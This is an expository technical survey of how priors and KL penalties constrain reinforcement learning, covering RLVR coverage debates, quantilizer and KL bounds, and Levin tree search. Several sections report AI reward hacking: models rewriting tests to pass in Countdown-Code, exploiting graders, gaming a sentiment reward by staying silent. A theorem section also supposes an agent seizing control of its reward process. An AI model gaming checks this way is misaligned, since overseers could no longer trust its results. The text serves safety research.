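| 0.001 | 48 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 497 | 3,000 |

When the gradient is 3,000, the reward has little effect, and training pulls the policy towards the prior's mean. Far from the data, that mean may be little better than a guess.

To isolate the effect of the variance, Rudner and colleagues gave the prior a fixed mean that reached 60% of optimal performance. They then set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state and trained on simulated locomotion tasks. At lower variances, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns dropped or stagnated. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

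The problem persisted even when Rudner and colleagues kept the variance of their neural-network priors above about 0.01 in their main comparisons. A minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but it doesn't make the prior's variance increase away from the demonstrations. Averaging several networks or adding regularisation during cloning didn't fix the problem either.

Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a model that makes predictions by comparing a new situation directly with the recorded ones. It is "non-parametric", meaning its capacity grows with the data and doesn't depend on a fixed set of network weights. Its variance is small near the demonstrations, so the penalty holds the policy close to what the expert did. The variance grows further away, which weakens the penalty and lets the policy explore.

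The cleanest test used a simulated robotic hand that had to unlatch and open a door. All the priors had the same mean and differed only in variance. Following the mean alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained with the neural-network variances succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, while training with the Gaussian-process variance brought success to nearly 100%. So a badly calibrated prior made the trained policy much worse than simply following the demonstrations' average action.

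Starting from 25 demonstrations, the full method reached a stable 90% on the door task within 100,000 interactions with the simulator. AWAC, an earlier method that keeps the policy near the data without an explicit prior, needed four times as many. On HalfCheetah, a running task, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen. The method takes more computation, though Rudner and colleagues call the increase modest. A training epoch on HalfCheetah took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds with 15,000.

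A Gaussian process helps when demonstrations are missing, but not when they all share a mistake. After 1,000 visits to a situation, its prediction that people choose A would be as confident as any other model's.

### Can reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its prior?

For a language model, the prior is the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

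The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring coverage.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models solved more when k was large. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

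Training can raise average accuracy while reducing coverage. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model almost certainly solves the first but has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second. The trained model's pass@256 is therefore about 51%, compared with nearly 100% for the base model.

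To check whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses among hundreds of attempts, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning for the hardest school-level problems it solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. They have weaker evidence for their further claim that all of the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but that test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

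A KL penalty doesn't explain the loss of coverage, because Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared six training algorithms. When they added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. Distillation, in which a model learns from the worked answers of a stronger one, did widen coverage. It supplies better demonstrations, so it changes the prior itself.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *The Invisible Leash?* by counting individual questions. Across the models they examined, more questions had a verified success only before training than only after it.

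#### The replies

One reply is that the training runs were too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team kept a small KL penalty for stability but found that the penalty increasingly dominated training and discouraged useful changes, so they periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one.

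Such resets matter because they weaken the effective KL penalty. If each stage runs to its optimum, the first produces a policy proportional to π0(a)·exp(r(a)/β), and the second, starting from that policy, produces one proportional to π0(a)·exp(2r(a)/β). After m stages, the effective penalty strength is β/m. In the ten-action example, B's share rises from 5.7% after one stage to 77% after two and 99% after three. An action with zero prior probability would stay at zero, and the resets would amplify an error in the reward just as they amplify B's advantage.

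*Scaling Up RL* reports pass@1 improvements of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Both sides expect higher accuracy at k = 1, so these figures don't settle the argument. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes more direct evidence from ProRL, another study of prolonged training, which reported lasting gains in coverage on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones, and plateaus on others.

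Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue almost the opposite about the length of training. Their 7-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is so close to 100% that more training on the problem can't improve it. More training can, however, concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often and make it lose others. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

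They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the gains did not show in the total. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

GRPO, the most common algorithm, learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, because it scores each answer against the average of its group. The NVIDIA recipe therefore filters such problems out. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead give every wrong answer a negative score. This makes the sampled mistakes less likely and moves their probability to other answers, possibly including a correct one that the model hasn't yet sampled.

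Their full method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, is three problems out of 30. They also overstate the argument about saturation, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% will sometimes produce a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 40%.

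#### Where the matter stands in 2026

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives the broadest sceptical evidence on whether RL helps models solve new problems. It compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. When answer length was tightly limited, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. With enough room, the trained models were right more often on problems that both could finish. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang then resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these apparent gains held up. All the starting models had already learned long-form reasoning, mostly through distillation, so there may have been less left to discover.

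Other tasks give different results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look things up with a search tool. Some questions required two searches, with the second query depending on what the first one found. *AuXSpec* (2026) covers a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of programs, and its test set has about 300 problems.

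| Task | Attempts per problem | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools (Zhai and colleagues) | 64 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Two searches in sequence (Zhai and colleagues) | 64 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Program specifications (*AuXSpec*) | 256 | 33 | 1 |

The search result is weak evidence by itself, because a 5–1 split would arise fairly often by chance. In a comparison that bears more directly on human demonstrations, Zhai and colleagues also trained the model to imitate 200 expert solutions to the same training problems. On the sequential questions, the imitation-trained model solved three problems that the base model couldn't, but failed seven that the base model could solve. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitation-trained model couldn't, and failed one that the imitation-trained model solved.

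The specification result is much harder to dismiss. After 256 attempts, the starting model had solved 85.7% of the problems, fewer than the trained model solved in eight attempts. But the gap between the two models shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points as attempts rose from 128 to 256, so the starting model could probably solve some of the 33 problems with more attempts.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and treats them as proof that training builds new abilities. The features suggest that training changes how the model works, but they don't show that the base model would have failed in 256 attempts, because the trained model may be using a different process to reach answers the base model could already reach.

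Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already do, which lets it produce solutions it previously lacked. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. A complete solution then has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000, so for practical purposes it is missing from the prior even though every step is present. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 35% of the time.

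This also explains why the starting point matters so much. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that training mainly sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That description fits most of the results above, though "consensus" overstates the level of agreement. The results all come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

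Theory doesn't settle the dispute. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can't succeed unless the base model covers the desired behaviour well. Chen, Huang and colleagues say that the minimal conditions are still unclear. Nobody in the dispute claims that ordinary training on a model's own samples can find an output whose probability is exactly zero. Language models rarely assign exact zeros unless developers exclude unlikely tokens, so the practical question is how low an output's probability can be for training to still work.

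In the ten-action example, suppose training visits the situation 10,000 times and draws eight actions on each visit. If the policy didn't change, it would draw B about 80 times, so training could reinforce it. If B's prior probability were one in a million instead, there would be a 92% chance of never drawing it.

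## How optimisation exploits unlikely actions in the prior

Some actions that are unlikely under the prior are harmful, and a flawed reward may rate one of them highest. The action's low probability is then the main protection against it, and optimisation weakens that protection. A quantilizer can multiply an action's probability by at most a fixed factor, but a KL limit that sounds strict can let a one-in-a-million action become the usual choice.

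### The quantilizer's bound

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the prior, can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before. The same factor limits expected harm. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and is never negative, then

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a)·c(a)

The inequality holds for every possible c, so designers don't have to specify c. If they trust that people rarely do harm, they can limit harm without listing everything that might go wrong.

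However, the inequality concerns the learned prior, while the designers' trust is in the people. Suppose demonstrators do something harmful once in 10,000 choices, but the prior puts it at once in 500. This could happen if the records contain only 500 visits to the situation and one of them was harmful, which has about a 5% chance. With q = 0.01, the limits are:

- Using the demonstrators' true rate: 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%
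- Using the learned prior: 0.002 / 0.01 = 20%

The twentyfold error in the prior becomes a twentyfold error in the limit. The 20% figure is a worst case, which occurs when the score ranks the harmful action near the top. If the score were unrelated to harm, the rate of the harmful action would stay around 0.2%.

The factor also compounds if the system quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1 at each of five steps, a particular sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. To keep the total factor at 100, the system would have to use a q of about 0.4 at each step or rank whole plans instead.

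Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound, because the chance that an action appears among N draws is at most N times its prior probability. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* tested what happens below that bound on 60 simulated robot tasks with safety rules, such as avoiding obstacles and human hands. The verifier predicted each candidate action's outcome in a physics simulator, and the researchers deliberately added errors to its predictions.

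| | Safe completion | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Extra sampling still helped slightly on average, but the errors removed most of the safety benefit. In one group of tasks, chosen because the effect was strong there, increasing the number of samples from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%.

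Rejecting every candidate that the verifier predicts is unsafe doesn't solve this. When the researchers applied this rule to one set of saved decisions, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates, because a larger sample contains more actions that the verifier wrongly rates as safe. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that true reward also eventually fell in text generation as the number of candidates grew. Favouring high-scoring answers without always choosing the top one reduced the loss.

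### Carey's tests with human demonstrations

Carey worked out when the quantilizer's guarantee applies by splitting true performance into the score and a part the score leaves out. If the omitted part is never positive and lowers demonstrators' performance by at most k on average, it lowers a quantilizer's by at most k/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.01, that limit is 1. No other strategy with the same limit on how much likelier it can make an action can guarantee better performance.

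The quantilizer's guarantee fails if the hidden part of an action's value can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose demonstrators split their choices equally between actions with hidden values of +1,000 and −1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the bad half. In that case, only copying the demonstrators exactly has a guarantee.

His 2019 experiments compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on a deliberately flawed reward. He recorded 901 runs of Mountain Car himself. He and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs of Hopper in about four hours, and he used 380 recordings of Video Pinball from a public dataset. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recorded runs by the flawed reward and trained a behavioural clone on the top fraction.

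The reinforcement learners exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The Mountain Car agent, rewarded for being far to the right, stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. The pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective every time.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it, while those for Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because that was the only task where the guarantee applied. Lack of data may be one reason, since keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 runs of Hopper, but only nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball. Carey also used small networks and five training runs per setting, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

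### What a KL budget allows

A KL budget of b nats lets the trained policy be at most b nats from the prior. To see how much this allows, let p be the probability of some harmful event under the prior and P its probability after training. Merging all actions into two groups, harmful and harmless, can only reduce the KL divergence, so

P·ln(P/p) + (1 − P)·ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≤ b

Expanding the logarithms gives

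P·ln(1/p) + (1 − P)·ln(1/(1 − p)) − h ≤ b

where h = −P·ln P − (1 − P)·ln(1 − P). This is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is never more than ln 2, or 0.69. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it leaves

P ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 10 nats, the limit is 10.69 / 13.82, or 77%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 76%. A policy can reach 76% by multiplying the probabilities of all harmful actions by the same factor and reducing those of all other actions by a common factor.

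A quantilizer's KL divergence from the prior is at most ln(1/q), because no probability ratio exceeds 1/q. So it is possible to compare the two methods at the same budget, again for an event with a prior probability of one in a million:

| KL budget (nats) | Simplified KL limit | Exact KL limit | Quantilizer with ln(1/q) equal to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 12% | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
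| 5 | 41% | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 2.2% |

The quantilizer limits the largest ratio between an action's probability under the policy and its probability under the prior, while the KL budget limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can make the harmful event about 760,000 times as likely because its other actions bring the average down.

Keeping the event's probability below 1% would require a budget of about 0.08 nats. Always choosing A in the ten-action example uses 0.11 nats, so a budget that strict would stop the policy from even dropping the eight useless actions. A quantilizer doesn't have this problem, but it limits good actions just as much. An excellent action with a prior probability of one in a million would also reach only 2.2%.

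An error in the prior matters less under a KL budget, because p enters through its logarithm. In the earlier example, a budget of 3 nats lets the optimised policy take the action up to 40% of the time if the prior matches the demonstrators' true rate of one in 10,000, and up to 59% of the time at the learned rate of one in 500. This smaller effect is not very reassuring, because the limit is already 40% with an accurate prior.

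A KL penalty also limits how far training can move the policy from the prior. If training improves on the prior, the penalty must be smaller than the gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a slightly tighter limit for idealised gradual training in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They then use Pinsker's inequality, by which the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2). This allows a change of 71 percentage points at 1 nat and sets no limit at 2 nats or more. For rare events, the logarithmic limit is much tighter.

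Moya and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can't be relied on to reduce errors without reducing correct answers. Suppose a verifier accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones. In a second case, it accepts the same answers, but the correct ones are now wrong and the wrong ones are now correct. The rewards are identical in both cases, so training makes identical changes. Anything that makes errors rarer in the first case therefore makes correct answers rarer in the second.

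The penalty doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the policy and the prior. More checks by the same verifier don't help either. A penalty may still work in a particular case, but a guarantee that covers every case needs information about which accepted answers are correct.

### Closeness to an imitator

Developers who penalise distance from a cloned policy usually hope to stay close to the people whose behaviour was cloned. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the cloned policy doesn't guarantee staying close to those people.

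Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The people's divergence from the imitator is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. If the trained policy equals the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

Behavioural cloning makes this gap easy to miss. It minimises the divergence of the human action distribution from the imitator's, which becomes large when the imitator gives too little probability to common human actions. Giving a little probability to actions people never take barely increases it. In the example of one harm in 10,000 choices, overestimating the rate twentyfold adds only 0.0016 nats to the training loss.

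KL divergence is still better than some alternatives, such as total variation distance, which Cohen and colleagues also consider. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any event. With a limit of 0.1 on this distance, a policy can move ten percentage points of probability to the reward-maximising action, however unlikely that action was under the prior. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximising actions gain probability. This would be a problem even if the prior copied the demonstrators perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that had zero probability under the prior.

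### When something unprecedented happens

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. The imitator initially gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. It then increases the weight of programs that predict people's actions well, and its predictions are a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

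An event is unprecedented if it hasn't happened before in the agent's history, and simple if a short program can recognise it. One example would be the first time that the agent's next action is likely to send an email to the White House. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that the imitator uses to predict people. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and after that predicts actions that achieve nearly the maximum reward.
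2. The variant needs Δ extra bits to recognise the event, state the reward function, specify how much reward to aim for and search for a policy that gets it. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so the data can't change their relative weights.
4. Every program has such a variant. When the event happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
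5. The reward-seeking policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ·ln 2 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2, which gives a looser limit.)

If Δ is 20 bits, for example, the divergence is at most 14 nats. This limit covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, so it is the same whether the agent pursues the reward for a hundred steps or a million. An agent could also imitate people with no divergence until the event happens, then use all the divergence the limit allows. The limit is the same even if the people would never behave that way.

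The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the budget. This is dangerous only if such a policy behaves unacceptably and the agent is capable enough to find it. Cohen and colleagues think both are plausible for a very capable agent whose reward differs from what its designers want. Such an agent might, for instance, take control of the process that sets its reward. They trust the demonstrators to avoid such outcomes, but not to behave well in every respect.

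It is much less clear how small Δ would be in practice. Cohen and colleagues describe its constant part as small, enough to implement a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but concede that the term for the target level of reward is harder to interpret. A program of only 125 bytes has 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, which a strict budget for the agent's whole lifetime would exclude. But spread over a million actions, 693 nats is less than 0.001 nats per action, so a developer who monitored only the average per action could easily overlook it.

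#### Why more data helps so slowly

More demonstrations don't weaken the third step, because the original program and its variant agree on all of them. They help only by leaving fewer simple events that are unprecedented. Once an event has occurred in the demonstrations, the imitator has seen how people respond to it, and the agent needs one that hasn't occurred. The simplest remaining event may take a longer program to recognise, which would increase Δ.

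Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm. For example, reaching step 10¹² is an unprecedented event with a very short description, however many ordinary steps came before it. Step 10¹⁰⁰ and some much later steps are equally easy to describe.

This part of the argument is weaker for real systems, because the proof includes events arbitrarily far in the future. A system that runs for a billion steps will never reach step 10¹⁰⁰, so simple new events might become scarce within its lifetime. But time is not the only source of novelty. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

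### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a real language model, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, and this rating, scaled from 0 to 1, was the teacher's reward. A conversation ended after 256 tokens.

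The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token but had trouble setting its strength. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty stopped mattering, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained it in three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned much less than the others.

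With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the rating model scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction but could not reliably produce empty replies.

Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. After several silent turns, the base model assigns a high probability to more silence, so staying silent adds very little divergence. This resembles the theorem, in which the agent's divergence increases once, when it switches to a simple pattern.

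GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation and kept the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Despite the lower average, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor total divergence rather than the average per token.

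A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a pattern certain if its prior probability is one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data would answer a student with repeated silence. If they are right, the trained policy was further from real people than from the base model. Their view is plausible, but it is a guess about the data, since they did not count cases.

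They also acknowledge that Mixtral isn't a Solomonoff inductor, and they consider both the base model and the training too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment also doesn't support the theorem's link between high reward and simplicity, because silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with its being a good way to earn this reward. The experiment does show, for one model, one task and an automated judge, that a fairly tight KL budget can leave room for behaviour plainly worse than the base model's.

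### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments test parts of this argument, but not its central case, in which an agent imitates people until something unprecedented happens. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on rare bad demonstrations. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target and submit the answer as code, but they could also edit the test so that it always passed.

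The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept every demonstration that passed the test, as developers often do, including those that passed by cheating. About 1.2% of the 15,599 demonstrations they kept involved cheating.

After imitating these demonstrations, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning quickly changed this, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not learned to cheat without the demonstrations ended up cheating 96% of the time. If it had cheated 1.2% of the time at the start, the KL formula would give a divergence of only about 4 nats per problem for that change.

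The model also copied its teacher's way of cheating, by rewriting the test. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead.

Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on 2,000 demonstrations each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated, to separate the effect of the share of bad demonstrations from that of the amount of data. Cheating started later with 5%, and in two of the models it also levelled off at a lower level. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, even after training on the contaminated data. Two of the eight models the team tested without demonstrations learned to cheat anyway, so a clean prior isn't complete protection. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists other studies in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviour already present after pretraining.

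KL penalties do help in some experiments. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary learned reward model, training gave much better results with a KL penalty than without one. Training without the penalty gave better results when the reward model was deliberately pessimistic.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which a model trained without a KL penalty exploited the grader in up to 49.8% of cases. Adding the penalty reduced this to zero, but it also prevented most of the useful learning, since the penalised model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

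*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined whether a better choice of strength could avoid this trade-off. It compared three policies in four small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, the intended policy and one that exploits the reward. Let J be the reward each policy receives and D its distance from the starting policy. A penalty of strength λ ranks the intended policy first only if

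- J(intended) − λ·D(intended) > J(start), so that improving is worthwhile, and
- J(intended) − λ·D(intended) > J(exploit) − λ·D(exploit), so that exploiting is not.

The first condition requires a small enough λ, and the second usually requires a large enough one. With a KL-based distance, the researchers found no λ that met both conditions in two of the four worlds, in any of ten runs with either of two rules for picking actions. In the other two worlds, a suitable λ existed in none or four of the ten runs in one world, and in five or all ten in the other, depending on the rule. Even where a suitable λ exists, developers have to find it, which *MONA* points out is hard if overseers can't detect the exploitation.

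The ten-action example shows that a suitable penalty strength β may not exist. Always choosing B incurs a penalty of 6.91 nats, while always choosing a particular one of the eight minor actions incurs 4.39. Suppose that minor action is harmful and the flawed reward gives it 1.1, compared with 1.0 for B. It then has both a higher reward and a smaller penalty than B, so every value of β favours it.

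Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. But according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had generally dropped the penalty by early 2026 so that models could move further from the base model, although some developers kept it for stability. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about the weakness of a KL constraint, so it has little bearing on training without one. There is then even less to stop training from amplifying a rare harmful action that the verifier accepts.

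## Mixing the prior with a uniform distribution

Relaxing the KL penalty can't bring back an action with zero prior probability, but uniform mixing can, because it changes the prior itself. With K available actions and a mixing weight α, the mixed prior is

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α)·π0(a | s) + α/K

Neither term can be negative, so leaving one out gives a lower bound:

- π_mix(a | s) ≥ α/K, so every action keeps at least that much probability.
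- π_mix(a | s) ≥ (1 − α)·π0(a | s), so no action loses more than a fraction α of what it had.

Giving the uniform distribution a weight of α = 0.1 lowers any action's probability by at most a tenth of its original value, but it can multiply a neglected action's probability many times over. Developers don't need to know which actions the demonstrators neglected, or why.

In the ten-action example, B's probability becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.0109, and A's becomes 0.82. The table uses the same rewards (0.6 for A, 1.0 for B) and penalty strength (β = 0.1) as before. Its last column shows what would happen if nobody had recorded B.

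| | Original prior | α = 0.1 | α = 0.1, B never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.001 | 0.0109 | 0.01 |
| Reward advantage B needs over A | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| B's share after training | 5.7% | 42% | 40% |
| Average draws to see B once | 1,000 | 92 | 100 |

The uniform part supplies 92% of B's new probability, so the single visit in the records now hardly matters and the last two columns are nearly the same. B's actual advantage is 0.4, so A still comes out slightly ahead. B would overtake A at an α of about 0.14.

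Mixing also limits any policy's KL divergence from the mixed prior to ln(K/α) nats, which is 4.6 nats here. This divergence can exceed the policy's divergence from the original prior by at most ln(1/(1 − α)), or 0.11 nats.

But the uniform part gives the same probability to B and to the harmful action among the eight minor ones. The harmful action's probability rises from 0.0124 to 0.0211, and the reward advantage it needs over A falls from 0.43 to 0.37. Mixing makes both actions more likely, and the harmful action goes from twelve times as likely as B to twice as likely.

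### Levin tree search

In some kinds of search, a path's prior probability sets an upper limit on how long the search can take to find it. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search for problems with one decision-maker, known rules and no randomness. The paper tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one permanently stuck.

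The search keeps a list of the paths it has reached but not yet extended. Each path has a depth d, the number of actions taken so far, and a probability π, the product of the prior probabilities of those actions. The search repeatedly removes the path with the lowest d/π from the list. If that path reaches a goal, the search stops. Otherwise, it "expands" the path by adding one longer path to the list for each available action.

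Dividing depth by probability is necessary because a search that ranks paths by probability alone can run forever without reaching a goal. Suppose the first step leads, with probability 1/2, into an endless corridor where only one action is ever available. Every point in the corridor has probability 1/2, so a search that always takes the most probable path would follow the corridor forever and never reach a goal of probability 1/4 on the other branch. If the search instead takes the path with the lowest d/π, it reaches the goal, because d/π is 8 for a goal at depth 2 and exceeds 8 in the corridor from depth 5 onwards.

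The number of paths the search takes off the list before it finds a goal of depth d* and probability π* is at most 1 + d*/π*. The proof takes four steps:

1. Write c for the goal's cost, d*/π*. Extending a path increases its depth and can't increase its probability, so its cost always rises. Everything the search takes before the goal therefore costs at most c, and these paths form a tree.
2. Apart from the starting point, every path in the tree lies on the way to some leaf (a path with no extension in the tree). A leaf of depth d accounts for at most d of them, so the tree contains at most 1 plus the sum of the leaf depths.
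3. Each leaf has d/π ≤ c, so its depth is at most c·π.
4. Each path divides its probability among its extensions, so the probabilities of the leaves add up to at most 1. The leaf depths therefore add up to at most c.

*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) states the upper bound in this form and also proves a lower bound. The number of paths whose d/π is no greater than the goal's is at least d*/π* divided by roughly the search's typical depth times K − 1. A very large upper bound therefore usually means a long search.

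The bound depends only on the solution that takes the least search to reach, so it is pessimistic when there are many solutions. If half of all paths of a certain length are solutions but each is improbable, sampling paths from the prior finds one almost at once, while Levin tree search searches the shorter paths first.

### Mixing at each step or over whole paths

Suppose the only solution takes ten steps, with four actions available at each. The prior gives the right action a probability of 0.5 at nine steps and one in a million at the other. The path's probability is 0.5⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the bound is about 5 billion expansions. A breadth-first search that ignored the prior would cover every path of up to ten steps in 1.4 million expansions, so one badly wrong step makes the prior worse than no prior.

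There are two ways to mix in a uniform distribution. With mixing at each step, the policy in effect tosses a weighted coin before every action: with probability 0.95 it follows the prior, and with probability 0.05 it picks at random. The right action then has a probability of 0.4875 at the nine ordinary steps and 0.0125 at the bad one:

10 / (0.4875⁹ × 0.0125) ≈ 514,000 expansions

With mixing over whole paths, the policy tosses the coin once, at the start, and then either follows the prior all the way or acts at random all the way:

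10 / (0.95 × 0.5⁹ × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 0.25¹⁰) ≈ 202 million expansions

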